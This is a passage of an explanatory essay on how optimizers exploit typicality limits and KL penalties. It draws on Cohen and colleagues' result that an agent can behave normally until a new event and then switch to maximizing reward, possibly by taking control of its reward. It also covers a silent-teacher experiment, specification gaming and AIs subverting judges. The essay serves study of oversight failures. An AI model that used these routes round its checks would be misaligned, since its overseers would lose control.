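An optimum can also lie inside the region but so close to the edge that, for practical purposes, it is at the edge. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies a penalty of β × KL(Q‖P), with the two distributions in the opposite order from before. The region here is the set of all ways to divide probability among several strategies, and each corner puts all the probability on one strategy. The penalty becomes infinite if the system gives zero probability to a strategy that the base policy uses, so the optimum is never at a corner. But if the top-scoring strategy beats every other by at least Δ and the base policy uses it with probability q, the others together receive at most β(1 − q)/Δ. With β = 0.05, Δ = 1 and q = 0.01, the top-scoring strategy's probability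 rises from 1% under the base policy to more than 95%.

The best-scoring option can lie inside the allowed region, away from its edge, and still be bad. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider options described by n numbers between 0 and 1, with a continuous true value. Suppose the designers approve a score only if it stays within some tolerance of true value on all but a small share of options. However strict they make this test, some continuous score will pass it and still be highest at the worst option. Roughly, one can build such a score by adding a spike to the true value at that option, thin enough to pass the test. The worst option might be deep inside the allowed region. Cross and colleagues call this construction not particularly natural, and they stress that their result does not show how likely training is to produce such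 a score.

### When the edge is harmless

The edge of an allowed region can be a good place to stop. At the edge of the disc of radius 1.5, for example, a little more fertilizer than usual still helps. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes an approach that could give other accepted regions similar edges. The training examples seem to mark out a domain in which people can judge confidently, and a system that learned only from positive examples might identify regions with no doubtful cases. If it did, the highest-scoring accepted option would be at the edge of the accepted region but well inside the intended one.

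The edge may contain the best options as well as bad ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best state, with each quantity at 5 and a true value of 20, lies on the boundary. But the designers score only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure.

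Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a true value of 18, and no quantity can fall below 0. At first, raising the score also raises true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a quantity as how much true value a small increase in it adds, divided by how much of the limited resource the increase uses up. Here it is 1 divided by twice the quantity's current level, so revenue starts at 1/6 and diversity at 1/12. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises true value until all four quantities reach 5. An optimizer that continues past that point lowers true value, ending with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0, for a true value of 14.1.

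If the optimizer has to hold diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement only to 3.74, and the true value rises to 19.5. If it can let diversity and well-being fall as low as 4, the true value is 19.7. All three results lie on the boundary of what is possible, and two of them are better than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in models like this one, optimizing a score that omits some quantity can do unlimited damage if an omitted quantity can fall far enough. A typicality limit that keeps the omitted quantities near their usual levels prevents that, though designers may find it hard to write such a limit for quantities they have not thought of.

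Including everything in the score would not make every edge safe either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose score rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the possible combinations have a curved outer edge. Every point on that edge maximizes some score that rises with both quantities, including the point where the agent serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody. Some regions have no bad points on their outer edge, but Cross and colleagues consider those regions unnatural too.

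These models don't show how often reaching an edge does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an answer with experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. It describes each policy, or way of acting, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and both the score and the true value are linear functions of the description. If the directions in which the two increase fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and climbs the score as steeply as it can will raise both at first. The true value can start to fall only after the optimizer hits a face and has to change direction, and it may keep rising even then.

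True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and the scores, and the faces came from what was possible in each world, not from a typicality model. Still, the result suggests that reaching a boundary risks a loss but doesn't guarantee one. True value can also fall without any boundary if it is curved, as it does in the fertilizer example once x passes 1.

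Karwowski and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the optimizer before any true value within a given angle of the score could begin to fall. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true value on average, depending on the kind of world. A very tight typicality limit also loses value. The fertilizer disc with a radius of 0.5 stops the optimizer well before any damage begins, so the farmer gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 he could have had.

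## How search finds what the typicality model failed to rule out

An optimizer can also pick a bad plan from the middle of the accepted region if the typicality model wrongly accepts one. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one atypical plan in a million. An engineer who tests it on 1,000 random atypical plans has a 99.9% chance of seeing no mistakes. But an optimizer that searches a billion will find about 1,000 wrongly accepted plans. If these outscore the typical plans, the optimizer chooses one of them.

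The expected number of false accepts is the error rate multiplied by the number of atypical plans searched. A model with a thousandth of the error rate would leave about one false accept in a search of a billion plans, but searching a trillion would bring the number back to 1,000. To keep the number from rising, the error rate has to fall as fast as the search grows.

Mistakes may also cluster, as Glow's did with the house numbers. A model with a tiny average error rate can still wrongly accept almost every option of one kind, and an optimizer that finds one such option can find others by varying it slightly.

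### Which plan wins

The optimizer may come across false accepts without choosing one. Suppose it scores 1,000 false accepts and a million typical plans. If the scores of both groups follow the same bell curve, the top plan is a false accept only about once in 1,000 searches, because false accepts make up about a thousandth of the accepted plans.

The result changes if the two groups have different spreads. If typical scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million typical plans scores about 4.9. If the false accepts have the same average but twice the spread, the best of the 1,000 false accepts scores about 6.5, and the top-scoring plan is a false accept more than 99% of the time. With half the spread, the best false accept scores about 1.6, and the top-scoring plan is practically never a false accept.

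Atypical plans may well vary more widely than typical ones. In the cauldron example, typical plans all bring a few buckets of water, while atypical ones range from doing nothing to flooding the workshop. But a model that measured how much water each plan moves would rule out floods most reliably, and the atypical plans it missed would mostly move an ordinary amount of water in an odd way. The danger therefore depends on whether the atypical plans that the model misclassifies as typical also tend to score highly.

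Chemists already run searches of this size, using docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a digital library fits a target protein. The score is an imperfect guide to whether the molecule works. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that scores improve with the logarithm of library size, and that larger libraries are more likely to contain molecules that score well because of flaws in the scoring. These errors are in the score rather than in a typicality model, but both kinds become more common as the search grows.

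Even so, larger searches seem to find better drugs. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search found more potent molecules, and molecules with better docking scores were more likely to work in the laboratory. The comparison is weak because the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, but *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other screens with similar results. Good molecules became more numerous along with the artifacts. Chemists can also tolerate some artifacts because they test many of the top candidates before relying on any, a protection that an optimizer lacks if it acts on its single top choice.

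### Close to the imitator but far from the people

The count takes the model's error rate as given. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal learner leaves openings that an optimizer can use. The paper studies an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and kept close to a base policy that was itself learned by imitating trusted people.

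Developers commonly train language models in a similar way. They first train a model to imitate text, then reward it for answers that a learned model of human preferences rates highly, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the earlier model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the penalty discourages the language model from drifting away from the earlier model and exploiting weaknesses in the score. Some methods omit the penalty. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes one such variant and notes that the training objective then becomes plain reward maximization.

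With a fixed KL budget, the accepted region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the imitator is within the budget. A false accept is a policy that is close to the imitator but far from the people the imitator copies. Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that such a policy's KL divergence from those people can be infinite.

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If a shop is within one kilometre of both a house and a school, the house and the school are at most two kilometres apart. KL divergence has no such property. Suppose trusted people never send a certain kind of email, but the imitator has seen too few cases to be sure and gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent copies the imitator exactly. Then:

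KL(people‖imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats

KL(agent‖imitator) = 0

KL(agent‖people) = ∞

The last value is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the people never do. An agent that always sent the email would still be only ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats from the imitator.

Imitation learning usually makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which penalizes the imitator for missing things that people do but only lightly for adding things they don't. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that KL(expert‖policy) can be estimated from demonstrations, but estimating KL(policy‖expert) requires access to the expert's own policy. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how to learn an imitator with a small KL(imitator‖teacher), and finds that feedback beyond the teacher's actions gives a statistical advantage. If KL(imitator‖people) were finite, the imitator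 would never do anything that the people never do, and neither would an agent at a finite KL divergence from the imitator.

### Waiting for something new

Proposition 1 shows only that an imitator can leave an opening. By Theorem 1, an ideal imitator always leaves a particular opening, which is a switch to maximizing the score after something new happens.

The ideal here is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. Programs that predict the data badly then lose weight to those that predict it well. Cohen and colleagues' imitator watches trusted people act and predicts their next action by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

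Suppose the records end in December 2029. One program predicts that people will carry on as before. Another predicts that they will carry on as before until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes the agent's score. Both programs fit every record equally well, so the second has less weight only because it is longer. If its extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight.

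The proof applies this trick to every program at once:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened, such as the arrival of 2030.
2. Give each program a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that people will maximize the score.
3. If each twin is at most Δ bits longer than its original, it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. It keeps that share until E, since the two make identical predictions up to then.
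4. Added together, the twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of score-maximizing actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a score-maximizer would give it.

It follows that an agent which starts maximizing after E has a KL divergence from the imitator of less than Δ bits, however long it continues. More exactly, for any target v below the best achievable expected score, some policy beats v at a cost of less than

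Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits.

Here K stands for the length of the shortest program that does a job. K(U) is the length of a program that computes the score, and K(E) of one that recognizes the event. The last term is the length of a program that computes v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. It is hard to interpret, though simple patterns in how well the imitator predicts would shorten it. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible actions, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. (Cohen and colleagues state the bound as Δ divided by log 2, which is looser than what their proof gives if the logarithm is natural.)

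The 20 bits in the example were probably too few. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would use 693 nats. But the agent uses them only once, and a budget stated per token, the unit of text a language model handles, grows with the length of the text. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the fine-tuning settings tested stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token. An agent that could accumulate 0.3 nats per token would have 693 nats after 2,310 tokens, or a few pages of text.

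The agent can save up its budget because the budget covers its whole lifetime. A patient agent uses none of the budget while it acts exactly like the imitator, so it can do that until E and then use the entire budget on the switch. The argument holds however safely the trusted people behaved.

The theorem is about the score and doesn't show that a policy maximizing it would be harmful. To reach that conclusion, Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of how people reward it, and that the agent is clever enough to see this. They call the first assumption fairly plausible. Someone who thinks the score has a harmless maximum can accept the theorem without expecting harm.

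Measuring closeness by total variation instead of KL divergence could make things worse. Theorem 2 concerns total variation, and it applies even if the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. Suppose they never flood the workshop, but a flood scores highest. With a total variation budget of 0.05, the agent can move 5 percentage points of probability from its lowest-scoring plans to the flood. Any finite KL budget measured from the people themselves would still rule out the flood, so the trouble with the KL budget comes from measuring it against an imitator.

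### Why more records barely help

The amount of data does not appear directly in the bound, even though an imitator with more records should resemble the people more closely and might therefore be expected to stay safe at larger budgets. More data matters only through K(E), which rises as the simplest new events get used up over time. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest in your second month of life.

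This helps only slowly. Proposition 2 shows that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". Some enormous numbers, such as a 1 followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions, so a simple event always lies ahead.

That event may be so far ahead that an agent with a limited lifetime would never reach it, which would protect us from that agent. But an agent that waits only until its age has doubled will pass a power of two, and we can specify that step by its exponent. Apart from some overhead, this takes about log₂ log₂ t bits at step t, or 4.9 bits after a billion steps and 6.3 bits after 10^24 steps. Multiplying the length of the record by a quadrillion therefore adds only about 1.4 bits, or one nat, to the description of this particular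 switch.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The base policy was Mixtral's own prediction of what the teacher would write.

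A fixed penalty per token didn't work well because it no longer restrained the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They left out one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

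The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Suppose a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens. In 250 tokens, the teacher can fit five normal exchanges for a total of 4.5, or 31 silent ones for 15.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more exchanges.

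Most of the divergence from Mixtral came early. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further divergence. This matches the proof, where an agent diverges once to switch to a simple pattern. With a budget of 10 nats, the agents could not stay silent every time, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

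| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

So the teacher became worse and simpler as the budget grew. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats are large, though they average only about 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token over the whole transcript. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in one episode out of 22,000, and with 20 nats, something the base policy does in one out of 485 million.

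Longer conversations showed why the total budget matters. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on transcripts of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token. Even so, the teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, when empty replies use little of the budget.

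Whether silence was a false accept depends on how often real teachers fall silent. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly not replying to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent with a 10-nat budget stayed within it relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to real teachers. That seems likely, but it rests on a guess about the data rather than a count.

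### From the ideal learner to trained systems

Cohen and colleagues call their use of Solomonoff induction the main limitation of the negative results. No computer can run it exactly, and no existing model reasons so carefully. They argue that if a problem arises for an ideally careful and open-minded predictor, we should be wary of it as real systems become more careful and open-minded. This gives some reason for concern, but we can't infer from it how much weight a trained network gives to strange switches in behaviour.

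According to the theory, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can find them by searching for a high score. The experiment also did not test this, because silence is simple whether or not it maximizes anything. It showed that an agent can easily steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would probably not follow. Cohen and colleagues add that both their base model and their training were too weak to test the theory directly. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), repeats in its abstract that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

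Later studies suggest that how much an agent searches during training also matters. The theorem guarantees that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but RL has to find it by chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a threshold in the number of successes an agent samples. Training strengthens what the base model already tends to do until successes pass that threshold, after which the agent takes up the new action and applies it widely. The paper covers one kind of task and one family of algorithms, but it suggests that a switch worth 693 nats might remain undiscovered, since no agent would sample it by chance.

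Gradual learning weakens that protection. Silence throughout an episode may be very rare, but a single empty reply is much more common, and an agent rewarded for one can build up to many. In a related result from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model never solved the hardest groups of test problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem, yet RL kept improving and had its largest advantage over a simpler training method on those groups. A count of how often the base model does something can therefore greatly underestimate what training will find.

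On the web forum LessWrong, readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* disagreed about how much of a problem new situations are for an imitator. One argued that an agent able to extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate better, because people can recognize a cure for malaria as a success even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which an optimizer alters very slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary of a lesson in which nobody speaks would look odd, even if each empty reply seemed likely after the one before.

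The 2024 paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes the agent wary of simple new events. An open-minded agent cannot rule out that such an event will bring a huge loss, for the same reason that an open-minded imitator cannot rule out that people will start maximizing the score after it. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor and is never the first to trigger the event. Like Solomonoff induction, the method is not computable, and it blocks harmless new events along with dangerous ones.

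## Whether an agent has to search against its own typicality limit

The relocation claim assumes that the agent searches the accepted region for the highest-scoring outcome. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in several 2022 posts that designers do not have to build such agents. If he is right, a typicality model could contain many errors that do little harm, because the agent would not be searching for them.

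### Two ways to care about schoolwork

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) gives the example of a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the boy acts the same either way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near that teacher. The boy who cares about ratings works this out and spends less time on his homework. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors. Perhaps his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, for a plan to scribble certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to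 look for that plan, since it involves no work.

Turner called the first boy's way of thinking grader optimization, meaning that the agent's main aim is to get a high output from some evaluating function. An agent can use such a function without being a grader optimizer. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't searching for whatever would make it give the highest possible rating.

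An optimizer with a typicality limit has two parts that work against each other: one searches for high scores, and the other rejects whatever looks odd. Turner quoted a comparison of this design to a toaster that contains a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. He would rather have an agent whose own motives lead it to ordinary plans. Asked for a burrito, such an agent would cook one and would never consider a poisoned burrito that could fool the typicality model.

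Such an agent can still make mistakes. One reader suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but argued that the boy does not seek out such errors and would avoid them if he saw them coming, because he would get less work done.

He also said that he usually considers at most three plans. That makes a large difference in the earlier example, where false accepts are about a thousandth of the accepted plans and their scores have twice the spread of typical plans' scores. If an agent draws accepted plans at random and picks the highest-scoring one, its chance of picking a false accept depends on how many it draws.

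| Accepted plans compared | Chance that the top one is a false accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% |

An agent that compares three plans is hardly worse than one that picks an accepted plan at random. For agents like this, Turner's objection seems correct, and the warning about false accepts in the relocation claim mostly doesn't hold.

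### Where the three plans come from

The table assumes the three plans are random draws, but an agent that achieves difficult things cannot draw its plans at random. As one of Turner's critics pointed out, something must have selected those plans, and we need to know what it selected them for.

Yudkowsky's objection to agents that settle for "good enough" also applies here. One stage of an agent's thinking that picks the extreme can produce an extreme result, even if every later stage settles for "good enough". Suppose a drafting stage ranks a million accepted plans by score and sends the top three to the next stage. The agent then compares only three plans, but in the example above all three will usually be false accepts. An agent that settles for "good enough" may also build a second agent that maximizes, if that is the easiest way to get an acceptable result, because nothing in its standards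 rules this out.

The danger of a ranking stage depends on whether its criterion favours plans that the typicality model wrongly accepts, which it may do by accident. In the cauldron example, the stage that saves disk space picks the flood only if the flood's plan is shorter than the others. So knowing that an agent makes its final choice from a short list isn't enough to tell whether that stage is dangerous.

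Turner sketched his preferred kind of agent in code. It starts with an empty plan, generates five changes, adopts the first one it expects to yield more diamonds (the goal in his example), and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. A critic thought this looked like an ordinary optimizer. Turner replied that making local improvements is very different from finding the best of all possible plans. He added that the agent would generate changes it had learned from making diamonds, not ways to fool its own judgement.

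The reply works better against isolated false accepts than against the edge. An agent that improves its plan step by step may never reach a false accept that lies far from anything it would think of. But a farmer who adds 0.01 units of fertilizer whenever the typicality model allows it will reach the edge of the 95% disc after 245 steps, without comparing more than two plans at a time. If he stopped after 100 steps, he would be at x = 1, where the true value is highest, so he does damage only by continuing past that point.

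Critics also doubted that an agent's own motives would be the right ones. The mother might end up with a boy who values challenging work and takes harder and harder courses as his grades fall. An AI that cares about diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and would have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The AI would think it had found a clever method, but its designers would think it was exploiting an edge case. Turner answered that motives, unlike a grader, do not have to be perfect. For example, someone who no longer salivates at the word "candy" still likes candy and still gets hold of it.

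That is plausible for small gaps in a motive, but the impure diamonds come from a motive that covers slightly the wrong things. An agent that has learned what "ordinary" means from examples can be wrong about the same cases as a separate typicality model. It will not search for those errors on purpose, but it may still come across them while looking for cheaper or faster ways to do something it considers ordinary.

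In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether an agent that rules out most plans is still maximizing over the rest. He observed that people already limit their search this way, yet they fall for scams and join cults. Turner replied that in most such cases someone else is optimizing against the victim. Dai thought that many crazy ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as one. He also worried that agents that maximize would outcompete those that don't. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer has to spend effort protecting its evaluations from the plans it considers.

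### A judge that can really identify burritos

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that under one condition a learner's search for reward would make it conservative without further help. Commenting on Yudkowsky's burrito problem, Christiano (2016) separated two cases. In the first, which he felt hopeless about, people show an AI some examples and hope that it will extend the concept of a burrito to new things as they intended. In the second, people have a process they can run to find out whether something is a burrito, and they worry only that the AI will make mistakes about it.

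Christiano saw little need for a separate theory of conservative concepts in the case with a real judge. If the AI can learn which things are definitely burritos, it can earn a high reward by making those. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each burrito the judge accepts, and expects the judge to accept an ordinary burrito with probability 0.999 and an odd one with probability 0.95. The ordinary burrito then has the higher expected reward, so maximizing expected reward keeps the AI near the middle of the concept.

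A second source of reward can make the odd burrito the better choice. If cheap ingredients add 0.1 to the reward for an accepted odd burrito, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, compared with 0.999 for the ordinary one. A penalty of 10 for each rejected burrito makes the ordinary one better again, because the expected rewards become 1.045 − 0.5 = 0.545 for the odd burrito and 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 for the ordinary one. The designers still have to choose the penalty but don't have to define "conservative".

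The approach then depends on the judge. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a judging machine that the AI could not subvert by seizing control of its ratings or by using poisons unknown to its builders. In an earlier reply to Christiano (2016), he had imagined an AI that learns how people classify burritos and then shows them a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito.

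Christiano answered that the key question was how much more powerful the judge must be than the burrito-maker. If the judge checks only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the maker's resources on each check, and all the checks together still use half the resources needed to make the burritos. The judge could also examine each step of a plan before the AI takes it, and look at the computation that produced the plan. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

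Turner doubted that an advantage of this kind would be enough. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. His estimates and Christiano's optimism are both judgements rather than measurements. In any case, most typicality models fall under the case Christiano considers hopeless, because their designers have examples of what they approve of but no process that can settle new cases. If they had a reliable process, they would have much less need for the typicality model.

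### When training does the searching

Turner's objection concerns how a finished agent makes decisions, and he explicitly set aside the use of a grader during training. But training can itself perform the search. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning, and a plan's reward is its score if the typicality model accepts it and zero otherwise. Training then strengthens any behaviour that produces high-scoring plans the model wrongly accepts. The finished system can repeat that behaviour out of habit, without comparing plans or representing the typicality model.

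The behaviour can be rare at first and still become common, because each success makes the next one more likely. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher is probably an example, since saying nothing requires no planning once training has made it a habit.

Christiano described a similar case he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group showed a robot how to do a task, which he remembered as putting a block into a slot, and trained it first to recognize success and then to produce what it would recognize as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. Christiano thought the group had fixed this by also giving the robot its joint positions. Although he told the story from memory, it shows how training a robot to pass a learned test can lead to behavior that the test wrongly counts as success.

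Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this pattern specification gaming, which is behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework because he is rewarded for right answers. He keeps copying because it works, and he may never have looked for flaws in the marking scheme.

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* argues that robust grading is unnecessary, since there are plausible accounts of successful training without it. The rewards have to be right only in situations the system meets, and only until it is capable enough to steer its own training. This is much weaker than requiring them to be right about every possible plan, but it is still demanding, because a mistaken reward makes training more likely to revisit the situation that earned it.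 If designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward it even once, the system may learn to pursue pictures instead of diamonds.

How designers use the typicality model therefore matters a great deal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a model that helps train or oversee it if that model supplies the training signal, or if the main system has become aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper model's output. A typicality model that only screens plans after training is therefore less likely to be exploited than one that helps set the reward. But developers can unintentionally undo this advantage if they build 100 versions of a system and release the one whose accepted plans score highest, because they are then searching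 for the typicality model's errors themselves.

### Telling the descriptions apart

Developers can settle much of the question for a conventional planning program by reading the code, where they can find every step that ranks options and count the options it ranks. Some learned systems can also be compared with and without search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can choose moves using a tree search that simulates how the game might continue, or using only what its network learned in training. It is harder to tell what happens inside a network that may have learned to plan.

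Experiments could help with those cases. Developers could give a system more time to plan, or replace its typicality model after training with one that makes different errors, and then have people thoroughly check a sample of the accepted plans. The results should depend on what has been searching against the typicality limit.

| What searches | More time to plan | A different typicality model |
|---|---|---|
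| The agent, as it plans | False accepts become more common | The agent moves to the new model's errors |
| Training | Little change | The agent repeats its old tricks, and the new model rejects many of them |
| Neither | Little change | False accepts stay rare |

Developers could also compare copies of the system saved early and late in training. If later copies produce more false accepts with the same planning time, training is probably finding the errors. The people who check the plans need a better test than the typicality model's own rating, or they will miss the same cases that it does.

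An agent's plans are also evidence of whether it is searching against its typicality limit. Turner expected an agent that aims at high ratings to make plans such as studying how its grader works, and he would have been surprised to see such plans from an agent that simply cared about diamonds. Similarly, a developer who finds a burrito-making system investigating its own typicality model has good reason to think the system is searching against that model.

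Finding no sign that an agent searches against its typicality limit would be weaker evidence than finding that it does. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that simple systems might seem to learn a concept perfectly because the test problems resembled the training problems. Similarly, an agent with few options may look as if it acts from ordinary motives because it has never had a higher-scoring alternative. The tests are more informative if developers plant some high-scoring outcomes that the limit wrongly accepts and that the agent could find if it looked.

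## Plans built from typical steps that produce atypical outcomes

Suppose a pepper merchant in a small town makes 1,000 deals in a season. In each deal she buys or sells one sack, and in the past about half her deals were purchases. An automated agent takes over her trading. It is scored on her profit, and a typicality model compares each deal with her records. Buying a sack is ordinary for her, so the model accepts every purchase. If the agent buys often enough, it ends the season with so much of the town's pepper that it can set the price.

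The typicality model correctly rates each deal as typical, but it rates only individual steps, so the plan to corner the pepper market passes. Showing unusual steps to a person, as Arbital suggests, would not help either, because the plan has none.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a small study of one training method, Heath (2026) imagines similar cases in other fields. A security system scored on its detection rate might learn to suppress false alarms by gradually narrowing its criteria. Each adjustment would be defensible, but after enough of them the system would miss new kinds of attack. A medical system might order tests that are each reasonable but together improve its performance figures more than they help the patient. Heath proposes to study these hypothetical cases.

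### How small departures add up

The merchant's own purchases and sales roughly cancel, so over 1,000 deals her stock usually ends within about 63 sacks of where it began. If it takes 186 extra sacks to set the price, the agent needs at least 593 purchases and at most 407 sales. Her usual way of trading would produce that many purchases in about one season in 450 million.

An agent that buys 60% of the time departs from her habits in each deal by

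0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats.

Someone who watched a few dozen deals would have trouble noticing the difference, but this agent makes at least 593 purchases in about 69% of seasons.

If the limit applies only to the average deal, the agent can do better by buying more often whenever it falls behind. To make an outcome certain with the least KL divergence, the agent acts as the base policy does in the rare runs where that outcome happens. If the base policy gives the outcome a probability of q, each of those runs becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence for the whole season is ln(1/q). This total equals the sum of the average divergences of the separate steps. A thousand steps at 0.02 nats each add up to 20 nats, and e^20 is about 485 million, so the agent can guarantee an outcome that has about one chance in 485 million under the base policy. Cornering the pepper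 takes 19.9 nats, which is within that total.

| Steps at 0.02 nats each | Total (nats) | Rarest outcome the agent can make certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 in 7.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1 in 2 × 10^17 |

With a penalty of β per nat, cornering the market is penalized by about 20β, so the agent will still do it if it adds more than that to the score.

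Designers could instead set one limit for the whole season. With a limit of 2 nats, the agent could buy about 53% of the time and gain 63 sacks on average, which is high but not unheard of. But an agent can save its allowance for one decisive change, as the silent teacher did in longer conversations. A fixed limit also becomes more restrictive as plans get longer, until the agent can do little except copy the merchant.

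### Why most long plans are harmless

Most things people build from ordinary steps turn out ordinary. A house is made of thousands of standard bricks and fittings, and a large program is mostly routine functions. If the merchant chooses each deal as she always has, her season nearly always ends as usual. But an agent that chooses typical steps for their combined effect can produce an atypical outcome.

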